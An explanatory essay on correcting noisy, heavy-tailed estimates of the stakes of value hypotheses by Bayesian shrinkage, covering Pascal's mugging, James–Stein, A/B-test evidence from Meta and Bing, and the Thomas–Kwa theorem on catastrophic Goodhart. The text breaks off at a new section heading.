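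In the first row, the speculative hypothesis has the higher posterior mean, although its median is lower and its stake has only a 42% chance of being the larger of the two. Its stake has a 6% chance of exceeding 100, and those extreme values account for more than two-thirds of its posterior mean. An agent that maximizes the mixture has to accept this ranking if it trusts the prior. Its choice will then depend more on how quickly extreme stakes become rare than on the typical stake.

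### Pascal's muggers again

The same formula applies to small probabilities, and it changes some published figures. In the more realistic of Russell's two models, the muggers Pascal might meet have different chances of being honest. The base-10 log-odds of these chances (practically the same as the logarithm of the probability when probabilities are tiny) are normally distributed with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2. Pascal's estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 3. Arnauld tells him to divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, enough to make him refuse an offer that appears to be worth 100 times his wallet.

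That figure appears to be a mistake. B is 4/13, or about 0.31. The median mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, but the average chance is 10 to the power of −16 + (ln 10 × 2²)/2, or about 10⁻¹¹·⁴. An estimate of 10⁻¹² is slightly below this average, so the correction raises it to about 10⁻¹¹·⁶. The other figures that Russell gives for the model are off in the same direction:

| Pascal's estimate | Russell's correction | Correction from the formula |
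|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Divide by 5,000 | Divide by 9 |
| 10⁻¹² | Divide by 225 | Multiply by 2.6 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | Multiply by 1,500 | Multiply by 900,000 |

Pascal needs the posterior mean because he is maximizing expected utility. Russell's corrections are much closer to those for the posterior median, which would divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by about 590. Using the mean, Pascal should accept the hundredfold offer, and a 225-fold discount would be right only if his estimate were about 10⁻⁸.

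Russell's qualitative conclusions still hold, but Arnauld's remark that wider errors would increase the discount is true only for estimates above the prior mean. If an estimate is above 10⁻¹¹·⁴, the corrected figure never falls below 10⁻¹¹·⁴, however noisy the estimate is.

The high average comes from very rare muggers. Those who contribute most to it have around a one-in-ten-million chance of being honest, which is more than four standard deviations above the median. Someone who doubts that muggers this likely to be honest exist should change the prior, because treating the estimates as noisier would not remove them.

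### Karnofsky's case for adjustment

GiveWell argued against ranking charities by multiplying rough guesses together. Karnofsky imagines having to ruin a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child, while guessing wildly that $1,000 for medical research could save two lives. Taking that guess literally would mean letting the child drown and giving the money to research. Karnofsky also objects that ranking by raw estimates gives charities no reason to be open about their work and donors no reason to investigate a claim that already looks outstanding.

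Karnofsky's remedy is the normal model, with mathematics by Dario Amodei. He applies it to Pascal's mugging by giving the value of an action a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mugger then claims a value of X, and the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. B is 1/(1 + X²), so the posterior mean is

X / (X² + 1),

or just under 1/X for large X. The more the mugger claims, the less the offer is worth.

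This result depends on a normal prior and on an error that grows with the claim. Karnofsky writes that the analysis extends to log-normal distributions if it is applied to the logarithms, but the conclusion changes. Suppose the stake has a prior median of 1 and a spread of one order of magnitude, and the error in orders of magnitude is as large as the claim itself, so that a claim of 1,000 has an error of three orders. The posterior mean is then about 22 for a claim of 1,000, 19 for a claim of a million and 14 for a claim of 10¹⁰⁰. Exaggerating further no longer raises the estimate, but a huge claim still counts for about as much as the average stake under the prior. In the normal model, a claim of 1,000 would be worth a thousandth of a unit.

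Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments. He agreed that estimates need adjusting toward a prior, and compared this to expecting someone who scored 150 on one IQ test to score lower on a second. But he denied that a normal or log-normal prior was right for Pascal's mugger. He also thought the post conflated whether to maximize expected value with how to calculate it. The same distinction applies to the mixture, since shrinkage changes the stakes that go into the sum but not the rule for choosing.

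Karnofsky rejects two common shortcuts. One is to multiply a suspicious estimate by a cautious-looking figure such as 10%. A fixed discount fails because the right factor, (m/ŝ)¹⁻ᴮ in the log-normal case, depends on how noisy the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior mean. The other shortcut is to claim a very weak prior and take rough estimates almost literally. A weak prior can still have a large effect on a weaker estimate. In Russell's model, a prior spread over two orders of magnitude gets 69% of the weight because the estimate's error is three orders.

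Independent evidence reduces the need for shrinkage. In the comparison above with a prior spread of one order of magnitude, the speculative hypothesis had a stakes estimate of 1,000 and a posterior mean of 33. If the agent had four independent estimates with a geometric mean of 1,000, each with an error of two orders, their combined error would be one order and the posterior mean would rise to 119.

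Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the spread of the prior. He took a raw estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that this put them in the top 5% for cost-effectiveness. The cost of saving a life through a typical charity then depends on how much charities differ:

| Range covered by the middle 95% of charities | Typical cost per life saved |
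|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | $260 |
| 2 orders | $670 |
| 3 orders | $1,700 |
| 4 orders | $4,500 |

Barry thought that GiveWell believed in a range of about four orders of magnitude, and that Giving What We Can, which recommended these charities, believed in a range of about one. His figures give only the center of the prior. A wider prior also increases B, which keeps an estimate closer to its raw value, so the two effects partly offset each other.

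Karnofsky did not want donors to apply the formula mechanically. He thought people could rarely quantify a prior for charities, and that a formula could be less accurate than an intuition that draws on many kinds of experience. He was skeptical himself partly because the further GiveWell looked into cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

### Learning the prior from a group

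An agent with many estimates can use them to learn the prior. This is easiest when the errors have a known variance σ². The variance of the estimates should be about τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² approximates the prior variance τ², and the average estimate approximates the prior mean. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior this way, then shrink each estimate toward the prior mean. Hierarchical Bayes methods put a further prior on the unknown mean and spread, and average over their possible values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version, which shrinks estimates toward a point between the prior's overall mean and the average of the estimates. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that his 2007 paper on decision trees also used a hierarchical model.

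The statistician A. P. Dawid considered a puzzle about an agricultural trial that compares many varieties of a crop to find the one with the highest yield. If each variety has a fixed, independent prior, the winner's posterior depends only on its own results, regardless of how many varieties it beat. Senn (2008) proposes a hierarchical prior as a partial resolution. The other varieties' results then affect the winner's posterior, because they are evidence about how much varieties differ.

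The James–Stein estimator is a classic example of learning from a group. For k estimates xᵢ with the same normal error variance σ², it multiplies every estimate by

1 − (k − 2)σ² / Σᵢ xᵢ².

With three or more estimates, the James–Stein estimator has a lower total squared error on average than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. Rasmusen explains this by starting with a single quantity μ, for which the ideal multiplier is μ²/(μ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimate's error. Computing that multiplier requires knowing μ, but the sum of the squared estimates for a whole group indicates how large the true values typically are. The shrinkage term includes the factor k − 2, where k is the number of estimates, so there is no shrinkage with two estimates.

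The earlier four-hypothesis example had stakes estimates of 10, 1, 1 and 0.1, or 1, 0, 0 and −1 on a base-10 log scale, where the squares sum to 2. If the errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the multiplier is 1 − 2/2 = 0, and all four estimates become 1, which is correct in that example. If the errors are half an order, the multiplier is 0.75, and the estimates become 5.6, 1, 1 and 0.18. (These are corrections to the logarithms. With equal noise, the further step from median to mean multiplies every stake by the same factor.)

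Standard methods can disagree when the group is small. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is labeled 50, with practically no noise. The labels on the other nine show the true number of coins plus the difference between the rolls of two twenty-sided dice, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine contain 45 coins, so choosing the box labeled 60 is a mistake because the box labeled 50 holds more.

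The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, leaving an estimated 5 for real differences. B is then 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the certain 50. The version of the James–Stein estimator that shrinks toward the group's own average, using k − 3, gives a multiplier of 0.30. This shrinks the label only to 52.0, so the chooser takes the wrong box. Nine estimates were too few to settle the choice, even with a known error variance.

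Large groups do better. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, studied online experiments at Meta, where the company uses the same data to choose product changes and to estimate their effects. Each effect is a ratio of the average outcome with the change to the average outcome without it. The simplest Bayesian method in the study, global shrinkage, uses one prior variance for every experiment. The hybrid method multiplies that variance by a local factor λᵢ, so the share of the raw estimate that survives is

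λᵢτ² / (λᵢτ² + σᵢ²).

The local factors have their own prior, and the method sets each factor to its most probable value given the data. A surprising estimate can therefore stay further from the prior mean than it would under global shrinkage. The calculation doesn't require repeated simulation, so it is practical for a large company.

Mudd and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated experiments in which the prior was wrong. In one set the prior had the wrong mean, in another the true effects had heavier tails than the normal prior allowed, and in the third the selection also depended on a second, correlated effect that the analysis ignored. Global shrinkage was best when the prior was right, but the hybrid method was more robust to errors in the prior and consistently outperformed the raw estimates.

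They then compared the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had replicated:

| Method | Mean absolute error (× 1,000) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 | 92% |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

Global shrinkage reduced the error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. The replications are noisy too, so even a perfect method would have shown some error. All three methods had about the right coverage, so the advantage of shrinkage was in the estimates, not the intervals around them.

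Mudd and colleagues also prove that shrinkage needs no extra correction for selection if each experiment has its own true effect drawn from the prior and its own data, because conditioning on the data already accounts for selection. A company that tests one change many times and analyzes only the successful tests does need a correction. An agent that estimates many hypotheses once each does not. If it instead keeps re-estimating one hypothesis's stake and saves only the high figures, it has the same problem as the company, and should either keep all the figures or model how it discarded the rest.

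### What a few value hypotheses can reveal

An agent with five value hypotheses has much less data for estimating B. Suppose it knows that its errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and its five log estimates have a variance of 2. The best guess for τ² is 1, which gives a B of 0.5. But a 95% confidence interval for the total variance runs from 0.7 to 16.5, so B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.94. With the same variance among 167 estimates, the interval for B would be 0.39 to 0.60. The earlier choice between credences of 0.9 and 0.1 depends on whether B is above 0.73, which the agent could determine with 167 estimates but not with five.

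These intervals assume that the agent knows σ. In an online experiment, the analyst can calculate the standard error from how much users vary, but a stakes estimate based on argument has no such figure. The agent can infer only the sum τ² + σ² from the spread of its estimates. If that sum is 2, the stakes might be nearly equal and the errors large, which calls for almost complete shrinkage, or the stakes might really differ and the errors be small, which calls for almost none. Adding more hypotheses would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate τ² from σ². To separate them, the agent needs repeated independent estimates of the same stake, and even these would not reveal errors that they share.

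Hierarchical averaging doesn't avoid the problem, because when the data provide little information about the prior's spread, the outcome depends largely on the agent's initial opinion of it. In the earlier example, the grounded hypothesis has a stakes estimate of 10 and the speculative one has an estimate of 1,000. Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities for prior spreads of 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude. The two estimates are only slightly more likely under the wider spread, so they raise its probability to just 55%. Averaging over both spreads gives posterior means of about 8 for the grounded hypothesis and 20 for the speculative one. The wider spread raises the speculative mean so much that the grounded hypothesis would win only if the agent were more than 93% sure of the narrower one.

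A group is also informative only if its members belong together. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) recommends basing the amount of shrinkage on the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios in an area of research, where each ratio is a true effect divided by the standard error of its estimate. Value hypotheses have no comparable collection of past estimates, and Karnofsky found it hard to choose a group even for charities. He asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending. An agent could likewise group total utilitarianism with other utilitarian theories, with all theories that count future people or with all moral theories, and each group could imply a different prior. Ben-Haim asks more generally where the probability distributions in Smith and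 Winkler's solution would come from.

The empirical part of a stake, such as a number of animals or the length of an illness, may still have a usable reference group. The agent may find earlier estimates of such quantities that researchers later replaced with better ones, learn from them how large the errors usually are, and shrink its estimate of that part accordingly. But if the error in the exchange rate is much larger, this will hardly improve the stakes estimate.

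## Heavy-tailed stakes and heavy-tailed errors

The log-normal corrections depend on how widely the stakes and the errors are spread. The shape of the two distributions far from the center matters just as much, but a handful of estimates gives almost no information about it. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, and so are power laws, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x^−α for some exponent α. *How much does performance differ between people?* points out that two heavy-tailed distributions may be enormously different from each other, whereas a heavy-tailed one and a thin-tailed one sometimes look much alike over the values of practical interest.

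### Why both tails may be heavy

A stake is often a product of several uncertain factors, such as the number of animals, the hours each one suffers, the intensity of the suffering and an exchange rate. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms is roughly normal, so the stake is roughly log-normal. If five independent factors each have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the stake has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.5, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude.

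Hypotheses that count future beings can lead to a power law. Suppose a population grows by 1% a year and faces a constant 1.5% annual risk of extinction. The chance of surviving t years is about e^(−0.015t), and a population that survives that long has grown by a factor of e^(0.01t). The chance that it ever grows by a factor of more than x is therefore x^−1.5. In general, the exponent α is the extinction rate divided by the growth rate.

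Errors can be heavy-tailed for similar reasons. An estimate that multiplies five guesses also multiplies their errors. The agent may also be unsure how noisy its estimates are. If the spread of the error could be either half an order of magnitude or two orders, very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution with the same overall variance. A standard model of this uncertainty replaces the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, whose tails fall only as a power of the distance from the center.

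### The discount under a power-law prior

Suppose the prior chance that a stake exceeds x is x^−α, above a lower cutoff of 1. The estimate has a log-normal error, so ln ŝ equals ln s plus a normal error with mean 0 and variance σ². (An error of one order of magnitude has σ = ln 10, or about 2.3.) Write ℓ for ln s. The prior density of ℓ is proportional to e^(−αℓ) for ℓ ≥ 0, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior density proportional to

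exp(−αℓ − (ln ŝ − ℓ)² / 2σ²).

Completing the square turns this into a normal density with mean ln ŝ − ασ² and variance σ², cut off below zero. If the estimate is far above the lower cutoff, the cut removes almost nothing. Converting the median to a mean adds σ²/2 to the exponent, as it did with a log-normal prior, so

E[s | ŝ] = exp(ln ŝ − ασ² + σ²/2) = ŝ exp(−(α − ½)σ²).

The agent multiplies every large estimate by the same factor, whatever its size:

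| Exponent α | Factor for an error of half an order | Factor for an error of one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.000002 |

Under a log-normal prior, the discount grows with the estimate. The next table compares a power law with α = 1.5 to a log-normal prior that has the same mean and spread for ln s. The error is half an order of magnitude in both cases.

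| Stakes estimate | Posterior mean, power-law prior | Posterior mean, log-normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 27 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 270 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 270,000 | 63 |

The two priors give similar results for an estimate of 10, but their results differ by a factor of more than 4,000 for an estimate of a million. The probability that the stakes exceed 100 is one in a thousand under the power law and about two in a billion under the log-normal prior. Few agents could tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

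Under either prior, a speculative hypothesis can outweigh a grounded one if its stakes estimate is high enough. Under the power law, for given error sizes, the required ratio between the two estimates is the same however large the grounded estimate is. Suppose the hypotheses have equal credence, the grounded one has a stakes estimate of 10,000 with an error of half an order of magnitude, and the speculative one has an error of one order. With α = 1.5, the speculative estimate must be about 53 times as high, or about 530,000. Under the matching log-normal prior, it must exceed a trillion. If the grounded estimate rose tenfold, the threshold for the speculative one would rise tenfold under the power law and about 1,800-fold under the log-normal prior.

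The constant factor applies only to estimates far above the cutoff, and larger errors raise the estimate at which it starts to apply. With α = 1.5, that estimate is about 70 for an error of half an order of magnitude, 280,000 for one order and nearly 10¹⁸ for two. For an estimate of 100 with an error of one order, the factor would give 0.5, which is below the smallest possible stake, while the exact posterior mean is 5.5.

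The noise must also not grow with the estimate. If the error in a mugger's claim spans as many orders of magnitude as the claim itself, a claim of 1,000 gives a posterior mean of 3.4 and a claim of a million gives 3.3, compared with a prior mean of 3. The mugger therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, even under a power law.

### Infinite expected stakes

Before any measurement, the average stake under the power law is

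∫ s × αs^(−α−1) ds, taken from 1 to infinity.

This equals α/(α − 1) if α exceeds 1 and is infinite otherwise. In the population example, it becomes infinite once the growth rate reaches the extinction rate.

If the average stake of an unmeasured hypothesis is infinite, any positive credence gives that hypothesis infinite weight in the mixture, and it outweighs every hypothesis with a finite average stake. The agent can't rank two such hypotheses, because both have infinite weight. A single measurement with log-normal error makes the average finite, however high the result. The agent would therefore give more weight to a hypothesis that nobody has studied than to one that a careful study found to have enormous stakes.

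Capping the possible stake makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the cap. With α = 0.5, the average is the square root of the cap, so a cap of 10¹² gives an average of a million and a cap of 10²⁴ gives a trillion. With α = 1, the average grows only with the logarithm of the cap, so the same two caps give 28 and 55. Priors just inside the safe range are also fragile. With α = 1.1, the average stake is 11, and stakes above ten billion contribute a tenth of it.

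The discount factor reaches 1 only at α = ½, where the prior mean is already infinite. An agent whose power-law prior has a finite mean must therefore discount large, noisy estimates, dividing them by at least about 2 when the error is half an order of magnitude and by at least 14 when it is one order of magnitude.

### When the errors have the heavier tail

Normal distributions work badly when a prior and an estimate conflict. Suppose the prior for a stake has a median of 1, the estimate is a million, and both have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The log-normal model centers the posterior on 1,000, which is implausible under either one because it is three standard deviations from each. The posterior is also exactly as narrow as it would have been if the prior and the estimate had agreed.

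*Bayesian Regression Models of Counts and Extreme Outliers* (2026) traces work on models that automatically reject outliers back to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews proofs that such models completely reject some of the information as the conflict between sources grows. In the simplest case, with one estimate of one quantity, the model discounts the source with the heavier tail. If the prior is normal and the error follows a t-distribution, a sufficiently extreme estimate barely moves the posterior away from the prior. If the prior has the heavier tail, the posterior follows the estimate.

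Multiplicative errors require this comparison on the log scale. For example, the log-normal prior from the table above has a mean of 2.4. If the error in ln ŝ follows a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of half an order of magnitude, instead of a normal distribution, the posterior mean is 3.4 for an estimate of 10 and 3.6 for an estimate of 100. It then falls to 3.2 for an estimate of 1,000 and 2.8 for an estimate of a million, and approaches the prior mean of 2.4 as the estimate grows further. A higher estimate can therefore lower the expected stake, because beyond some point it is stronger evidence of an error than of a high stake.

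A power-law prior doesn't prevent the reversal. With α = 1.5 and t-distributed log errors, the posterior mean also returns to the prior mean of 3. The constant discount therefore depends on the agent knowing how noisy its estimates are. If α is below 1, not knowing this is even worse, because the expected stake remains infinite even after the measurement.

Errors that follow a power law are an intermediate case. Suppose the log error has a density proportional to e^(−|ε|), so that the chance of overestimating a stake by a factor of more than x falls as 1/x. Under the same log-normal prior, the posterior mean levels off at 3.8 as the estimate grows. The agent learns from a large estimate that the stake is probably above average, but learns nothing more from additional zeros in the estimate.

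O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs don't cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. An agent that estimates many stakes from overlapping arguments would need such a model.

### The theorem of Thomas and Kwa

The posterior mean concerns a single estimate. A related theorem covers selecting harder and harder on a proxy without correcting it. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa introduced it in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) and proved it in a technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restates it. The proxy is V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V. Selection keeps only the cases in which V + X is at least t, and the theorem gives the average V among them as t grows.

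The average V returns to its unselected level, E[V], under three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If X₁ and X₂ are independent copies of X, then P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X > t) approaches 2, because a large sum almost always comes from one large term.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p > 1.

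Thomas and Kwa call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, because extreme selection does no better than picking at random. By contrast, the average V grows without limit if V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and X has a tail so light that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows. Normal and bounded errors meet this condition.

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high total. Under a normal distribution, each further step above the mean is much rarer than the last. Fewer than 1% of the cases at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. A very high total therefore most likely combines a fairly high V with a fairly high X. With heavy tails, a slightly larger value is almost as likely as a very large one, so a high total usually comes from one extreme term and one ordinary term. If X has the heavier tail, the extreme term is nearly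 always X.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges, using a bound h(t) that grows slowly with t. When V lies between −h(t) and h(t), the tail of X is so flat that X has almost the same chance of making up the difference for every such V, so selection barely changes the distribution of V. The other three ranges contribute almost nothing. If V is below −h(t), X must be larger than t to compensate. If V lies between h(t) and t − h(t), both terms must be moderately large, which is rarer than one extreme term. If V is above t − h(t), V is itself near or above t, which is much less likely than an extreme X because V has a lighter tail.

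In a worked example by Thomas and Kwa, mild selection raises the average V, and stronger selection then lowers it toward its limit. An agent that chooses among ten value hypotheses is selecting mildly, so it may be in the range where more selection still raises the average V.

### Applying the theorem to multiplicative errors

With multiplicative errors, the difference ŝ − s is usually larger when the stake is larger, so it isn't independent of s. The logarithms do fit the theorem, because ln ŝ = ln s + ε. V is then ln s and X is ε, and a tail that is heavy for the stake may be light for its logarithm:

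| Distribution of the error factor | Distribution of the log error | Average ln s under ever harder selection |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | Normal | Grows without limit if stakes have no maximum |
| Power law | Exponential tail | Neither part of the theorem applies |
| Heavier than any power law, such as a log error with a t-distribution | Subexponential | Returns to its unselected level if stakes are log-normal or follow a power law |

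Log-normal errors are heavy-tailed in the ordinary sense, but they don't cause catastrophic Goodhart here. In titotal's simulations, the top estimate was typically tens of thousands of times too high. Even there, harder selection would continue to yield larger true values if those values had no upper limit, though the estimates would remain far too high.

The theorem gives the average of ln s, but the mixture depends on the average of s. If the average of ln s grows without limit, so does the average of s, but the average of s can also grow without limit when the average of ln s does not. Suppose the prior is a power law with α = 1.5 and the errors follow the power law described above, where the chance of a factor above x falls as 1/x. For very high estimates, the average of ln s levels off at 2, while the posterior mean of s keeps growing as about 1.33 times the square root of the estimate.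 At an estimate of a million, the median stake is 4 and the mean is about 1,300. An agent that maximizes the mixture would act on the small chance that the estimate is roughly right.

### The assumption of independence

If V and the error X are independent, selecting on the proxy never lowers the average V, because for any fixed error x it removes only the cases with V below t − x. This guarantee no longer holds when the error depends on the true value, as it usually does. Thomas and Kwa themselves expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate.

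A reader who reviewed *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers its independence assumption implausible. People worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in ordinary conditions stops working elsewhere. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world filled with inanimate copies of human faces. The reviewer doubts that such failures behave like random noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, this is extremal rather than regressional Goodhart, and the theorem doesn't address it.

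Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that the average V keeps growing as the proxy rises unless the errors are also independent of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every value of V. But a very high proxy almost always comes from the noisy middle range, so the average V stops growing. They give its limit as 0, but the limit is 1, because within the middle range a higher V makes a very high proxy more likely. Their conclusion that the average V doesn't grow without limit still holds.

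Choosing the option with the highest proxy value can also be worse than picking at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case in which options with very low V have enormous errors, equally likely to be positive or negative, so the options with the highest proxy values are among the worst. The same would happen on the log scale if the hypotheses with the smallest stakes were also the hardest to estimate. For example, hypotheses about familiar harms to living people might have substantial stakes and modest errors, while a hypothesis about the welfare of very simple systems might have almost no true stake and an error of ten orders of magnitude.

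### When the second-highest score is better

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the top performers in a group can have less merit on average than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) explains their model, in which performance depends on merit and on a reinforcing process, such as word of mouth, that turns small early differences into large ones. The strength of this process varies more than merit does, so the highest performances come mainly from people who were lucky early and had strong reinforcement. Somewhat lower performances depend less on luck and are better evidence of merit. Denrell and Liu write in their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, that whether higher performance indicates greater ability "depends on whether extreme performance could be achieved by skill or requires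 luck".

*A normative theory of luck* describes an analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to reach only about 40th to 45th place. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. The comparison judges each act's first result by its next one, but later chart positions also depend on promotion and fashion.

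The same reversal can occur among value hypotheses if the agent doesn't know which estimates are noisy. Suppose half of the hypotheses are grounded, with a median stake of 10 and errors of half an order of magnitude. The rest are speculative, with a median stake of 1 and errors of two orders of magnitude. True stakes vary by half an order of magnitude within each group, and all distributions are log-normal.

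| Stakes estimate | Chance that the hypothesis is grounded | Average true stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 11 |
| 100 | 63% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 4 |

Hypotheses with an estimated stake of 100 have, on average, about seven times the true stake of those estimated at 10,000. The reversal would occur even if speculative hypotheses had the same median stake as the others. With a median of 1 in both groups, the average true stake would peak at 3.9 for estimates of about 30 and fall to 2.8 for estimates of 1,000. An agent that knew which group each hypothesis belonged to could shrink the estimates in each group separately, and within each group a higher estimate would again indicate a higher stake.

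Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found a related effect in *When More Selection is Worse* (2017), which occurs even when every candidate's noise has the same distribution. In their simulation, 50 firms each have a skill of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term that it keeps for life. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. The share of skilled firms rises steadily if luck is normally distributed, but if luck follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the share rises at first and then falls back to nearly 50%.

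Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of skilled firms among those above a performance threshold returns to 50% as the threshold rises if and only if luck is long-tailed. Luck X is long-tailed if, for any fixed y, P(X > c + y) / P(X > c) approaches 1 as c grows. When luck follows the t-distribution in their simulation, skilled firms make up 67% of those whose performance exceeds 1, but only 53% of those whose performance exceeds 10. With standard normal luck, their share rises from 76% above a threshold of 1 to 98% above a threshold of 4.

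If firms draw new luck in each period, the share of skilled firms rises steadily even with the heavy-tailed distribution. Survivors have passed many separate tests, and the early tests have moderate thresholds, so passing them is still evidence of skill. For value hypotheses, repeatedly discarding the lowest of a fixed set of estimates is like selecting firms with permanent luck. Estimating the surviving stakes again is like drawing new luck only if the new estimates rest on independent evidence rather than the original argument.

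### Fat tails in online experiments

Few fields have enough data to measure these tails, but online experimentation, or A/B testing, does. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analyzed about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of nearly 20 million users each. They measured how much each change improved the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.525%, about 24 times that.

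They modeled the true effects with a t-distribution, whose degrees of freedom correspond to α, and assumed normal errors of known size. The estimated exponent was 1.15 for this main measure and ranged from 0.84 to 1.32 for three other short-term measures. With an exponent of 0.84, the average effect is undefined. Two long-term measures had much thinner tails, with estimated exponents of about 4.

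Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, explain how fat tails change shrinkage. A normal prior shrinks every estimate in the same proportion. Under the fitted t-distribution prior, outliers hardly shrink, but small estimates shrink almost to nothing, because most changes do very little and a modest success is probably luck. If a change costs nothing to adopt, the company should adopt it when its estimated effect is above about 0.5 standard errors. If adoption has a cost equivalent to a 0.01% loss in quality, the threshold rises to 2.4 standard errors, but five times that cost raises it only to 3.6.

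Outliers keep nearly their full value because the errors are additive. For normal errors with variance σ², a result called Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean as the estimate plus σ² times the slope of the log density of the estimates. In a power-law tail, that slope is −(α + 1)/ŝ, so

E[s | ŝ] ≈ ŝ − (α + 1)σ²/ŝ.

The correction shrinks toward zero as the estimate grows. With the fitted exponent of 1.3, it is about 10% of the estimate at five standard errors and 2% at ten. With multiplicative errors, the correction is a constant fraction of the estimate, so an agent can't apply Bing's treatment of outliers to stakes whose errors span orders of magnitude.

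The best way to spend a research budget also depends on the tails. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) recommends a few large experiments when the tails are thin enough and many small ones when they are very fat. The paper's 2018 draft puts the boundary at α = 3. Below it, most of the value comes from a few huge successes, which even a small test can detect. Running 20% more experiments, with correspondingly fewer users in each, would raise Bing's expected gains by about 18%, according to the draft. A rough first look at many value hypotheses could be worthwhile for the same reason, but only if it can reliably distinguish an enormous stake from an enormous error.

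Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a mature search engine to other settings. They also note that if true effects were normally distributed but technical faults produced a few extreme results, an analyst would wrongly conclude that the effects had fat tails. They therefore discarded experiments with signs of trouble, such as an unexpected difference in size between the groups of users with and without the change. A very high estimate of the stakes could likewise come from a faulty argument, and the agent has no comparable routine check for one.

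Splitting the data can help show whether extreme results come from extreme effects or extreme noise. The 2019 overview describes a method by Dominic Coey and Tom Cunningham, who randomly divide each experiment in two and use the result from one half to predict the result from the other. If extreme results in one half recur in the other, they reflect extreme effects rather than noise. The method needs no explicit prior, but it needs many pairs of estimates with independent errors, and it can't detect a fault that affects both halves.

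## Choosing when the prior cannot be trusted

An agent with only a handful of value hypotheses has little evidence about the prior, the errors or the tails that shrinkage depends on. Several writers have argued that this makes Bayesian corrections unreliable or even misleading. Other methods need less information but depend on their own assumptions.

### Mistakes in the prior

Yudkowsky accepts on Arbital that the Bayesian correction would work with a perfect prior and perfect variance estimates. If either contains a large mistake somewhere, he expects a search over a very wide space of options to find it. The search favors options whose noise the agent has underestimated, because the correction leaves their estimates too high.

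For example, suppose stakes have a prior median of 1 and a spread of one order of magnitude, and one hypothesis has a stakes estimate of 1,000. If the agent thinks the error in that estimate is half an order of magnitude, the log-normal formula gives a posterior mean of 427. If the error is really two orders of magnitude, the correct posterior mean is 33, so the agent's estimate is still about 13 times too high after shrinking.

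This matters more when the agent searches over more hypotheses. An agent with five hypotheses can underestimate the noise at most five times, however many actions it considers. The danger grows if the agent generates hypotheses itself, since each new one is another chance to make that mistake.

Yudkowsky lists other conditions under which a wide search can work: very precise estimates, errors that the options mostly share, or a best option whose lead exceeds the uncertainty. Stakes estimates aren't precise, and an agent rarely knows whether the other two conditions hold. He suggests research on "mild optimization", in which an AI system doesn't push for the highest possible score, and on strategies that stay close to plans people have already approved. He adds that a search could exploit mistakes in the definition of "mild" or "close".

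### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

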